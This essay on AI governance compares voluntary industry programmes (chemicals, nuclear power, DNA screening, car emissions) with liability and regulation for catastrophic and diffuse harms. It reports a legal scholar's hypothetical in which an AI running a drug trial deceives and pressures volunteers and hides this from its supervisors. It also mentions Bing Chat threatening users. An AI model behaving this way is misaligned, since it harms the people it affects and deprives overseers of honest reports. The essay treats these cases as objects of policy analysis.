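During the 1980s the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The companies therefore had good reason to act together. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

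The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures and specialists members should have, but each company set its own targets. Every year, each member assessed its own progress and submitted a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke membership, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had expelled nobody for failing to meet the codes.

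King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical a plant released by its toxicity, then compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size and industry. The companies that joined the programme tended to be larger and better known. They were also dirtier than others in their sectors, as adverse selection would predict.

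Members then improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler analyses they improved more slowly, but the gap was no longer statistically significant after allowing for lasting differences between companies. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not make members improve faster.

Toxic releases from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have truthfully cited its falling emissions, and anyone without figures for non-members might have credited Responsible Care. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Similarly, AI developers' safety work has grown a great deal since they made their promises, but it might have grown anyway.

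Later research found a worse result for pollution and a much better one for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It tried to separate the effect of Responsible Care from differences in the kinds of companies that join, partly by using membership of the trade association before the programme existed. It estimates that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of reductions.

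Yet *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same researchers, found that participation prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A different method, which matches members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a fall of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller figure implies savings of $180m a year. The larger one depends on the debatable assumption that pressure from pollution regulators pushed companies to join but did not affect their accidents in any other way. A company under scrutiny for pollution may become more careful in general. Matching, for its part, can't adjust for differences that nobody recorded, so it is more certain that the programme reduced accidents than by how much.

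The two findings are compatible. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so a member that learns how to prevent one has a strong reason to do so. Cutting toxic releases mostly benefits the neighbours, and a member that already looked responsible had less reason to spend money on it. On this reading, which goes beyond what the studies measured, a voluntary programme works best where the company mainly needs information. AI developers would probably make better use of shared advice on keeping agents from damaging the developers' own systems than of advice on protecting other people.

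Critics of the early programme often blamed its lack of outside checks, so from 2005 the association required every member to obtain third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

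These results cast doubt on the idea that audits alone can rescue a voluntary programme, though they don't prove that certification did nothing. A plausible explanation is that auditors can only hold a company to the standard they are given. If the standard requires a management system but leaves the level of emissions to the company, the company can pass without cutting emissions. The auditors in the 2026 accord have much the same limitation, because they check that controls work as the developer intended.

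### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

INPO is the favourite example of admirers of self-regulation. Utilities created and fund it, and it sends experienced plant operators to inspect every American nuclear plant. It has about 300 staff and another 60 or so on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). It grades each plant and shares the grades with the chief executives of all its member companies, but not with the public. An executive whose plant is graded badly has to face colleagues who know about it and have a stake in what he does next.

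That stake is partly financial. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal statute, requires operators to buy as much private insurance as they can get. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all of them have to contribute, as Reddy explains. If an accident left $10bn to be shared equally among 50 operators, each would owe $200m. If carelessness at one plant added a 1-in-1,000 chance of such an accident each year, it would cost each operator an average of $200,000 a year. The total for all 50 would be $10m a year, enough to pay for a lot of inspections.

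The blogger Devanney stresses that no law created INPO, and he rates its inspectors far above the government's. But he adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. A statute requires operators to carry that insurance and to help pay for one another's accidents. So although INPO is formally voluntary, much of the pressure on operators to stay in it comes from the law.

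The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is also backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the commission its own assessment of a plant. The commission then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. They quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO and called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Members therefore knew that INPO could bring in a body with the power to stop them operating. In 2010, the co-chairman of the commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggested a similar body for oil companies, but only in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

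The country has had no nuclear accident since INPO began, according to *A Critical Moment for the Nuclear Safety Policeman* (Camacho 2026, Society of Environmental Journalists). But government regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so INPO can't take all the credit. Its hold on the industry may be weakening, as the same article reports that several nuclear start-ups are balking at joining. For 47 years the members were established utilities that would all have suffered from another accident. It is not yet clear whether the arrangement can survive the arrival of start-ups, which have less to lose.

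### What AI developers have

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable terms | Procedures, no target levels | A grade for each plant | Mixed, with thresholds that each developer sets |
| Outside verification | None | Inspection by experienced operators | Outside testers for some models, auditors under the 2026 accord |
| Penalty | Expulsion, never used | Referral to a regulator | Mostly loss of reputation |
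| Benefit of membership | A better public image | Access to insurance | A better public image |
| Pressure from the state | Possible new rules | A regulator that can close a plant | Bills in Congress, occasional informal pressure |

In most rows of the table, AI developers are closer to the chemical companies than to the utilities. They are better off than the chemical companies in one respect, because outside testers examine some of their models.

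The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, is the closest equivalent AI companies have to INPO. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws eight lessons for such bodies from aviation and nuclear power. The Forum is not known to inspect, grade or expel its members. Its members have a better record of disclosure than other companies, but this doesn't measure the Forum's effect, because companies choose whether to join, as they did with Responsible Care. Measuring that effect would require comparing how members' conduct changed after they joined with how the conduct of similar non-members changed over the same period.

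The Forum could copy parts of INPO by having its members agree to inspections and show the results privately to one another's chief executives. RAND has outlined a similar model for AI security, in which an industry consortium certifies companies that comply. But much of what made INPO work would be hard to reproduce.

Rivalry is the hardest obstacle. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition among nuclear utilities, so a utility had little to lose by showing another how it ran its reactor. INPO could borrow inspectors from one member to examine another. If Google lent an engineer to inspect OpenAI, she would learn things that could help Google compete. The Forum would need inspectors who worked for none of the developers, and they would be hard to find because the developers employ many of the people who understand these systems best.

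Inspectors also need to know what good practice looks like. Nuclear operators could compare a plant with dozens of others running similar equipment, but AI developers have no settled practice to compare against. Arbel, who favours voluntary incentives, points out that scores on safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can mistake a more capable model for a safer one. An early grading scheme might reward the wrong things. This also counts against a detailed statute, since a legislature would have the same trouble writing the standard.

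Outsiders would also find it hard to discover that an AI programme had failed. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law made chemical plants report their releases, whether or not they had joined the programme. They warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. If the Forum's members were no more careful than anyone else, the public might not learn this for years without a comparable duty to report.

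The state could supply several of the missing features without writing the safety rules itself. It could require developers to disclose test results, make them share the cost of one another's accidents, or let an industry inspector refer a failing company to an agency with power to act. Each of these would need legislation, so a programme as strong as INPO would still require a law, though the law could be much shorter. The 2026 accord is weaker than INPO because no inspectorate has the job of comparing the controls at all six companies and reporting the weakest to the other companies or a regulator.

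## Whether the test holds for catastrophic harm

A catastrophic harm is a rare loss so large that the party who caused it could not pay for it. American nuclear operators share the cost of one another's accidents because the worst accident could cost more than any one of them owns. Similarly, if a developer's model helped someone start a pandemic, no lawsuit could recover more than a fraction of the damage. The test is hard to apply to such losses, even though they look like the easiest case for law. It multiplies the loss by its probability, and too few catastrophes have occurred to measure that probability.

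### Paying for harm or preventing it

*Liability* is a duty to pay for harm after it happens, and *safety regulation* is a legal duty to take precautions beforehand. A developer that faces only liability may skip an outside test, as long as it compensates anyone its model later harms. If safety regulation requires the test, skipping it is illegal even if the model never harms anyone.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation works better. The table applies them to two invented cases.

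| | A model gives a firm bad tax advice | A model helps someone start a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The developer | The developer, though it may not know much |
| Could the developer pay for the harm? | Yes | No |
| Would anyone sue? | Probably, since the firm has a record of the advice | Perhaps not, if nobody can trace the pathogen to the model |
| Which costs less to run? | Liability, since few users will have cause to sue | Liability, but inspections are cheap beside the harm |

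A developer that must pay for harm has a reason to use everything it knows about its model, while a regulator must write rules knowing less. Courts also cost little until someone sues. Both points favour liability, but it hardly deters a developer that could not pay or that nobody would sue. Shavell suggests that liability suits ordinary accidents, and that activities posing significant hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, adds that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little and the threat of a lawsuit is too weak.

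### A loss too large to pay for

Suppose a developer could take a $500m precaution that would remove a 1% risk of a $100bn disaster. The precaution prevents $1bn of expected harm, so society gains $500m on average if the developer takes it. But the developer owns only $20bn and cannot lose more than that. Its expected liability is 1% of $20bn, or $200m, which is less than the precaution costs, so it skips the precaution.

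Lawyers call such a company *judgment proof*, because it could not pay in full what a court would order it to pay. According to Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, it treats any liability larger than its assets as though it were equal to them. If a precaution reduces the chance of a disaster, the company therefore takes it only if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of disaster × the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller

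This developer would pay for the precaution only if it had more than $50bn in assets. The trillion-dollar valuation OpenAI was seeking would not guarantee that it had enough, because a valuation reflects the profits investors expect, and they would expect much less from a company whose model had just caused a disaster. Social sanctions have a similar limit, since a company can't lose more business than it has.

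Safety regulation avoids this limit because it penalises developers for skipping the precaution, whether or not a disaster follows. Skipping it saves the developer $500m and adds $200m in expected liability, a net gain of $300m. If a regulator would catch the developer half the time, a fine of just over $600m would be enough to deter it, and the developer can afford that. In theory, then, the risk of catastrophe strengthens the case for law, because the unoffset loss is large and neither lawsuits nor lost customers can deter a company from risking more than it owns.

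Liability can still give developers a reason to take some precautions, depending on when they have to pay. Under *strict liability* a developer pays for any harm it causes, while under a *negligence* rule it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a different precaution costs $150m and halves the 1% risk. Under strict liability it cuts the developer's expected payments from $200m to $100m, which doesn't justify spending $150m. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the disaster happens, so it spends $150m to avoid $200m in expected payments. Shavell finds that the negligence rule generally makes judgment-proof companies more careful for this reason. But a court has to know what reasonable care would have been, which is hard when developers themselves are still working it out.

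Shavell also considers ways to restore the incentive, each with a weakness. One is for the state to make the developer buy insurance for the full $100bn. An insurer that could see whether the developer had taken the $500m precaution would charge $1bn without it and almost nothing with it, so the developer would take it. If the insurer couldn't see this, the premium would be the same either way, and the developer would have less reason to be careful than with no insurance, because its own $20bn would no longer be at risk. An insurer can probably check whether a test took place more easily than whether engineers took the results seriously.

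Requiring a minimum level of assets would exclude companies that could pay for the harm they cause on average but not for the worst case. Making investors or parent companies liable helps if they have money at stake and can control the developer. The threat of prison may deter an executive whose company could never pay, though criminal punishment is costly for society. Shavell notes that even under safety regulation, a company may take on too much dangerous work, because it doesn't pay for the risk that remains after it follows every rule. He suspects that a combination of policies would be best.

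### No tolerable first failure

Norms usually improve by trial and error. Druzin's proposal to scale back regulation and see what happens assumes that society can survive a poor result, but with catastrophic harm, the first poor result may be the disaster.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that the space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and that those successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings. If skipping a test carries a 1% chance of disaster each time, developers could skip it nine times and still have a 91% chance of avoiding disaster. They would have to skip it about 300 times without a disaster before anyone could rule out a 1% risk with 95% confidence. Six developers that each released four major models a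 year and skipped the test every time would need more than twelve years to reach that number.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes that courts make developers pay for near misses. A near miss here is harm that a company can afford to pay for, but that happened in a way suggesting it could easily have been far worse. The agent break-ins of 2026 might qualify.

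In his main example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it tricks and pressures people into joining and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10m in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn. The expected cost of that risk is $2bn, so each participant receives another $20m in punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation for the harm suffered.

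The developer pays while it still can, and the jury judges the risk after seeing how the system failed, which gives it more information than a regulator would have had when writing rules beforehand.

But the award in this example is too small to deter fully if the developer thought such a near miss was unlikely. If it put the chance at 10%, it expected to pay only $200m in punitive damages for a risk that cost the public $2bn on average. For the expected payment to match that cost, the award would have to be $20bn, enough to bankrupt the developer in the earlier example. The less likely a near miss is, the larger the award has to be, and the more likely it is to exceed what the developer can pay.

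Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if near misses are unlikely. He also concedes, in reply to comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that developers might prevent small accidents without doing much about large ones. For example, a developer might train its system never to deceive trial volunteers but leave it just as dangerous in other work. He would therefore tie the award closely to how much precautions against the small harm also reduce the large risk, though a court would find this hard to estimate.

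Weil's proposal also departs from existing American law. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award a high multiple of the ordinary damages, which in the drug trial is 200. There is no precedent for basing the award on harm that never happened. Weil thinks courts have the power to make these changes but that legislation is the more likely route. With a statute, developers would know what to expect before the first case. So even a legislature that preferred liability to regulation would probably have to pass a law.

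Weil suggests that the same law require developers to carry insurance whose coverage increases with their models' dangerous capabilities. Developers could deploy a model only if they persuaded an insurer to cover them or raised enough capital to insure themselves. This requirement might restrain executives who underestimate the risk or expect few near misses. Weil concedes that it is partly regulation, and it has the weakness Shavell identified if insurers can't tell which developers are careful.

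Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil responds that agencies understand frontier AI less well than developers do. He adds that no rules short of a global ban on models above some level of capability could ensure safety, and that rules enforce established precautions without rewarding anyone for inventing better ones.

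The last point is the strongest, since a developer that has met a fixed standard has little legal reason to look for anything safer. But regulation can be worthwhile even if it doesn't ensure safety. A rule that makes a developer halve a 1% risk of a $100bn disaster prevents $500m of expected harm. Weil himself allows for some prescriptive rules, since developers may be unable to protect their models from state-backed hackers, however much liability they face.

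### Probabilities in dispute

As in the earlier example of skipped testing, legislators who agree on every cost may still vote opposite ways because they disagree about the risk. The $500m precaution against a $100bn disaster breaks even at a risk of 0.5%, which is the precaution's cost divided by the loss.

If the loss were $10tn, the break-even risk would be 0.005%. Ruling out a risk that small with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 releases without a catastrophe. As the possible loss grows, the decision depends on a smaller probability, which is harder to estimate from experience.

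Many sceptics think such speculative harm can't justify a mandate. Casper and colleagues quote several of them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton, call probability estimates for the risk from highly general AI meaningless, because there is no past data to calibrate them. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, he said policy had to rest on empirical evidence. In an article on evidence-based policy, Bommasani and his co-authors argue that lawmakers should have strong evidence of the risks before they adopt "highly committal" policies.

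These sceptics are right that a mandate makes developers spend money now for benefits that may never appear, and that a state that acted on every speculative danger would soon run out of money. But refusing a mandate also depends on an estimate. A legislator who rejects the $500m precaution because the risk is too speculative is in effect assuming that the probability of the harm is below 0.5%. Weil, defending his proposal for punitive damages, similarly argues that any programme to reduce AI risk relies at least implicitly on an estimate of how large that risk is.

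Casper and colleagues object that the available evidence is biased. Developers decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023. Developers also fund or employ many of the researchers who might study them. Researchers also learn less about effects that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Tobacco and fossil-fuel interests once used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, though that doesn't mean today's sceptics are wrong. Casper and colleagues warn against treating the sceptics as a single camp.

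Their most useful suggestion is to separate *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that uncertainty about AI is a reason to adopt process rules that produce evidence.

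A reporting law can be worth passing even when the precaution itself isn't yet worth requiring. Suppose legislators think there is a 90% chance that skipping a $500m precaution is harmless, and a 10% chance that it creates a 1% risk of a $100bn disaster. The expected harm is $100m, which is less than the precaution would cost. Suppose also that a reporting law costing $20m would reveal whether the danger is real. One time in ten, the legislature would learn that it is and require the precaution, for a net gain of $500m. The reporting law is therefore worth $50m on average, more than twice its cost. It would still be worth passing if the reports revealed a real danger only half the time, but not if they revealed it only a third of the time.

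This doesn't contradict Bommasani and his co-authors, who reserve their high standard for highly committal policies. A duty to report test results commits a country to far less than a ban on a kind of model would. The argument fails, though, if the first disaster comes before the reports, or if the legislature can't act in time on what it learns.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

If expected harm is all that matters, an advocate can justify almost any rule. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1,000tn has an expected cost of $1bn, which would justify the $500m precaution. Nobody could prove that the chance is smaller, and even if someone did, the advocate could name a larger loss.

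Kolt's proposal to give the worst outcomes more weight in cost-benefit analysis of AI rules could worsen this problem. Writing in the Washington University Law Review on "algorithmic black swans", extreme harms from AI that are hard to predict, he argues that nearly everyone now neglects such outcomes. Developers compete on performance and don't bear most of the harm to society, and lawmakers overlook rare disasters in many fields. Conventional risk analysis also encourages lawmakers to dismiss dangers that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. Extra weight is a reasonable correction for that neglect, but it needs a limit.

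This reasoning is limited partly because it can also be used against testing. Someone could claim a one-in-a-million chance that six weeks of testing would delay a model that was about to prevent a pandemic. If a legislator has only bare possibilities to go on, she has no reason to prefer testing to a ban on testing. She needs evidence of a mechanism by which the danger could arise, and a reason to think the precaution would interrupt it. For example, if a controlled study found that a model gave untrained people real help with a dangerous pathogen, that would be a reason to test later models for the same ability. No similar evidence would support a ban on testing.

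Because budgets are limited, precautions also have to be compared with each other. Suppose one precaution removes a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe and another, at the same price, removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same catastrophe. The second is a thousand times better value, however large the loss. Ranking precautions this way doesn't show how much to spend in total, but it helps keep money from going to remote dangers when it would do more good elsewhere. Kolt also recommends using a varied portfolio of regulatory strategies and continuing to experiment with new ones. That seems sensible when no single estimate can be trusted enough to base the whole policy on it.

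### One supplier can defeat the norm

Makers of synthetic DNA have dealt with the risk of catastrophe for more than two decades, because some of the sequences that laboratories order from them could help to build a dangerous virus. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed how the technology could do harm without a disaster having to happen first. By the mid-2000s private organisations had developed software that suppliers could use voluntarily to screen orders, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

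Many suppliers now belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose common protocol draws on US government guidance. A supplier compares each order with sequences that carry biological risks. If it finds a match, it checks the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, calls the arrangement useful but largely an honour system. He is a supplier himself and faces the prisoner's dilemma. Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning away a customer, and a competitor that doesn't screen may win the order.

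The voluntary protocol doesn't reach suppliers that choose to ignore it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets two goals for 2030: more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or the machines that make it should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These goals suggest that today's coverage falls short of them.

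If 80% of suppliers screened and each caught 90% of dangerous orders, a dangerous order sent to a supplier chosen at random would have a 72% chance of being caught. If the buyer knew which suppliers didn't screen and ordered from one of them, the chance would be zero. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and disclosures to leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through. That conflicts with the usual advice to publish which companies keep a commitment, because a public register of suppliers that screen would also reveal which ones don't.

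In the earlier example of six developers that skipped tests, a law that reached all but one of them still removed most of the risk. But a screening law that reaches all but one supplier may achieve almost nothing if a determined buyer can go to the one that doesn't screen. AI models can present either kind of risk. The risk of accidents inside developers' own systems adds up across developers, so each careful one reduces the total. But someone who wants a model's help with a weapon needs only one capable model without safeguards.

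In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers were asking for binding rules on their own industry, much as AI developers have done, but the AI executives were asking for rules on another industry, which cost their own companies much less.

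The US government has moved part of the way. Its 2024 framework made buying from suppliers that screen a condition of federal funding for life sciences research, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records. A stricter policy replaced it on 5 November 2026, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main terms:

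- Researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it in the laboratory, from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and use screening tools verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency.
- NIST will test suppliers and screening tools instead of relying on companies' own assurances.
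- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and addresses the honour system's lack of checks and penalties, at least for federally funded research. But private laboratories can still buy from suppliers that don't screen, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to start screening. A later administration could also revise the policy without Congress. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports doubts that NIST will have enough money to do its part, and a warning from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins that the policy applies only within the United States.

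Congress could require screening across the whole American market. S. 3741, introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The House has a bipartisan bill too. As of 12 November neither had become law, and NTI was urging Congress to combine them and pass the result early in its next term. Suppliers abroad would remain a problem, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that many might adopt screening to keep access to American customers.

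Even a complete law would leave some risk. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one of many measures, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic of any origin. Screening is still a stronger candidate for a mandate than most AI safety promises, because suppliers already know how to do it and a regulator can test them by placing orders. AI developers have no equally settled procedure that a law could require.

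### The test restated

For a catastrophe, a legislature can't wait for losses to show that a norm has failed, and it won't get agreement on their probability. It can work out how much a law would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. A law passes if

credible reduction in the chance of catastrophe > total cost of the law ÷ size of the loss

The total cost includes what developers spend to comply and any benefits that users lose. A reduction in risk is credible if there is evidence of how the conduct could lead to catastrophe and good reason to think the law would prevent it. Demonstrations and near misses can supply that evidence before any disaster. If the precaution costs $500m, the regulator costs $150m and the loss would be $100bn, the law has to lower the risk by at least 0.65 percentage points to justify its cost. Legislators can then debate whether a reduction that large is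 plausible without agreeing on the exact risk. If it isn't, a $20m reporting law could still be justified, because it would have to lower the risk by only 0.02 points.

Catastrophic harm also changes the developer's side of the test. A penalty for causing a disaster can't take more than the developer owns, which limits how much it deters, so the law has to fine developers for failing to take the precaution, in an amount they can pay. The legislature should also count only the reduction in risk that remains after dangerous customers have moved to the least careful supplier they can reach. If that supplier is outside the law's reach and its model is just as capable, the reduction may be close to zero, even though every other developer is paying for the precaution.

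## Whether the test holds for diffuse harm

A diffuse harm is a loss that is large in total but small for each person who bears it. Under the original test, a legislator looks for one developer whose defection causes a large loss, and may never find one when the harm is diffuse. As Posner and Rasmusen remark, violations may be trivial singly but not in aggregate. A legislature that considered each violation separately could leave them all to social norms without noticing how much harm they do together.

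### How small losses add up

Suppose a developer skips a promised check of its budgeting assistant, and the assistant's small mistakes cost each of its 50 million users $4 a year in wasted time, or $200m in total. If skipping the check saves the developer $10m, the users' loss exceeds the saving by $190m. The original test can handle this case because one developer caused the whole loss, as long as the legislature adds up the losses of all the users.

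The test is harder to apply when many developers each do a little harm. Suppose forty developers leave out the marks they promised to put on AI-generated pictures. Each developer's unmarked pictures cost the public $5m a year, and marking them would cost the developer $1m, so each defection causes a net loss of $4m a year. A law that cost $50m a year to run would be far too expensive as a response to any one of these developers, but the forty defections together cause a net loss of $160m a year.

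Other harms appear only past a threshold. Suppose people keep trusting news photographs if up to five developers leave their pictures unmarked, but lose that trust if a sixth does, at a cost of $3bn. If exactly six developers defect, any one of them could have prevented the loss by complying, so each seems to cause the whole $3bn, and the six together $18bn. If seven defect, no single developer could have prevented it, so each seems to cause nothing. The actual loss is $3bn in both cases. Assessing each developer's defection separately therefore gives the wrong answer, so the legislature has to ask what all the defections cost together.

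### Why nobody punishes the developer

Users of the budgeting assistant have little reason to act. If complaining or switching to another assistant takes $5 worth of time, nobody will do it to save $4, and losing one user would hardly matter to a developer with 50 million others. If every user gave ten cents, they would have $5m for lawyers and a publicity campaign, but each does better to keep the ten cents and hope the others pay.

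As the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common benefit unless someone compels them or they receive a separate reward for taking part. Small groups can do better, because one member may gain enough to pay for the whole effort alone. If a single bank bore $20m of the $200m loss, it might hire the lawyers itself, and everyone else would benefit for free.

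Posner and Rasmusen point out that one advantage of having more punishers is that each has less to do. Fifty million bad ratings in an app store would hurt a developer, and giving a rating takes almost no effort. But a user may not notice that he wasted a few minutes. Someone who believes a fake picture doesn't know it is fake, and if she finds out later, she probably can't tell which developer's system made it or prove that it changed what she did. American courts allow one lawsuit on behalf of a large group of victims, which spreads the cost of suing, but the plaintiffs still have to prove who caused the harm.

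Journalists and campaign groups do some of this work for the victims. But they need data, and the developer of an AI system usually has most of the data about it.

### Adding up the defections

For diffuse harm, then, a law is worth having if

unoffset loss from all expected defections without the law − unoffset loss from all expected defections with it > cost of the law

If a law led thirty of the forty developers to mark their pictures, it would prevent a $120m loss and be worth its $50m cost. In the threshold example, a law that cut the number of defectors from ten to seven would save nothing, but cutting it to five would save the whole $3bn.

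The obvious objection is that this test would let a legislature regulate almost anything. Suppose chatbots begin every answer with a pointless sentence that takes two seconds to read. At 500 million answers a day, people would spend about 278,000 hours a day reading these sentences. If their time is worth $10 an hour, they would lose about $1bn a year, but it would still be ridiculous to ban these sentences by law.

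The main reply is that the test counts only losses that a law would prevent. Users can see the pointless sentence, and they can tell the chatbot to leave it out or switch to a chatbot that gets to the point. Those who do neither may not mind it, and some may like it, which offsets some of the lost time. The case for a law is much stronger when victims can't see the loss or can't avoid it.

Legislators also need to measure the loss, because a small error in the estimate per person becomes a large one across millions of people. If the budgeting assistant costs each user $1 rather than $4, the total loss is $50m rather than $200m. This harm is easier to measure than a catastrophe because it happens every day, so an experiment on a sample of users can often estimate it.

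The objection still has some force. Small burdens add up just as small harms do, so fifty laws that each pass the test could together ruin a small company. When a legislature adds up the harms, it should also add up the costs of complying with its other laws.

### The car makers' promise on carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide from cars is a good example of diffuse harm, because many car makers contribute to it and no single one's emissions noticeably affect the climate. In 1995 the European Commission adopted a strategy based on voluntary commitments, better information for buyers and tax incentives, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009). The European manufacturers' association promised in 1998 to cut the average emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, and the Japanese and Korean associations promised in 1999 to do the same by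 2009. The EU's objective was stricter, at 120 grams by 2012.

The average fell from 186 grams in 1995 to 163 in 2004, according to DieselNet's *European Commission proposes CO2 emission regulation for new cars* (2007). The manufacturers had cut 23 grams in nine years, and the Europeans had four years left to cut another 23 and reach 140. In February 2007, before the industry's deadline, the Commission concluded that the EU would miss the 120-gram objective without further measures, and it announced a law. Its pessimism was justified, since none of the three associations reached 140. According to DieselNet, the average was 153.6 grams in 2008 and 145.7 in 2009, when a recession helped lower it.

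The regulation of April 2009 set an average target of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and a target of 95 grams from 2020. The voluntary targets had applied to whole associations, so a company could fall behind without breaking any promise of its own. The law gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, though manufacturers could pool their results. For each car sold, a company that missed its target had to pay €5 for the first gram of excess, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for every gram after that. Once the target applied to all new cars, a company that sold a million cars and missed by 5 grams would owe €235m. From 2019 every gram cost €95, so the same miss would have cost €475m.

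At first the law looked like a clear success. Average emissions reached 127 grams in 2013, two years ahead of schedule, and the EU's climate commissioner said this showed the efficiency of its legislation, according to Zemo's *EC welcomes new data* (2014). The average had been 158 grams in 2007, according to Zemo's *European regulations for new car CO2 emissions enter into force* (2009), so emissions fell by about 5 grams a year after the Commission announced the law, compared with about 2.3 grams a year before. The law doesn't account for all of the difference. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, noted in *How Clean are Europe’s Cars?* (2009) that car makers were also responding to record oil prices and new national taxes based on emissions.

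But all these figures came from laboratory tests. The European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024) found that the average emissions of new cars on the road did not fall between 2009 and 2019, mainly because manufacturers had focused on laboratory results. They had exploited loopholes in the test requirements, and the auditors called the resulting gap between laboratory and road emissions "enormous" (Van Overstraeten, 2024, *EU Auditors Say Real CO2 Emissions From Most Cars Have Not Fallen*). Authorities in two of the three countries the auditors visited had not carried out the required checks on manufacturers either.

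A more realistic test became compulsory for new models in 2017. Emissions on the road finally began to drop in 2020, when stricter targets took effect and sales of electric cars rose. The auditors think the law contributed to this drop, although cars with combustion engines still emitted as much as before. So the law probably did reduce emissions, but only after a decade in which car makers met the target while emissions on the road barely fell. A large fine for a bad test result encourages companies to improve the result, which may be cheaper than reducing the harm. The voluntary agreement relied on laboratory figures too, so some of its apparent progress may not have been real either.

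### The code on disinformation

The EU took a gentler approach to disinformation. Online platforms, advertisers, fact-checkers and others agreed on a voluntary code in 2018 and strengthened it in 2022. It now has 43 commitments and 128 specific measures (Code of Conduct on Disinformation, *The Code*). In October 2024 the signatories asked for the code to be recognised under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Hermanns, 2025, *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*). The Commission and a board of national regulators agreed in February 2025, and the recognition took effect on 1 July.

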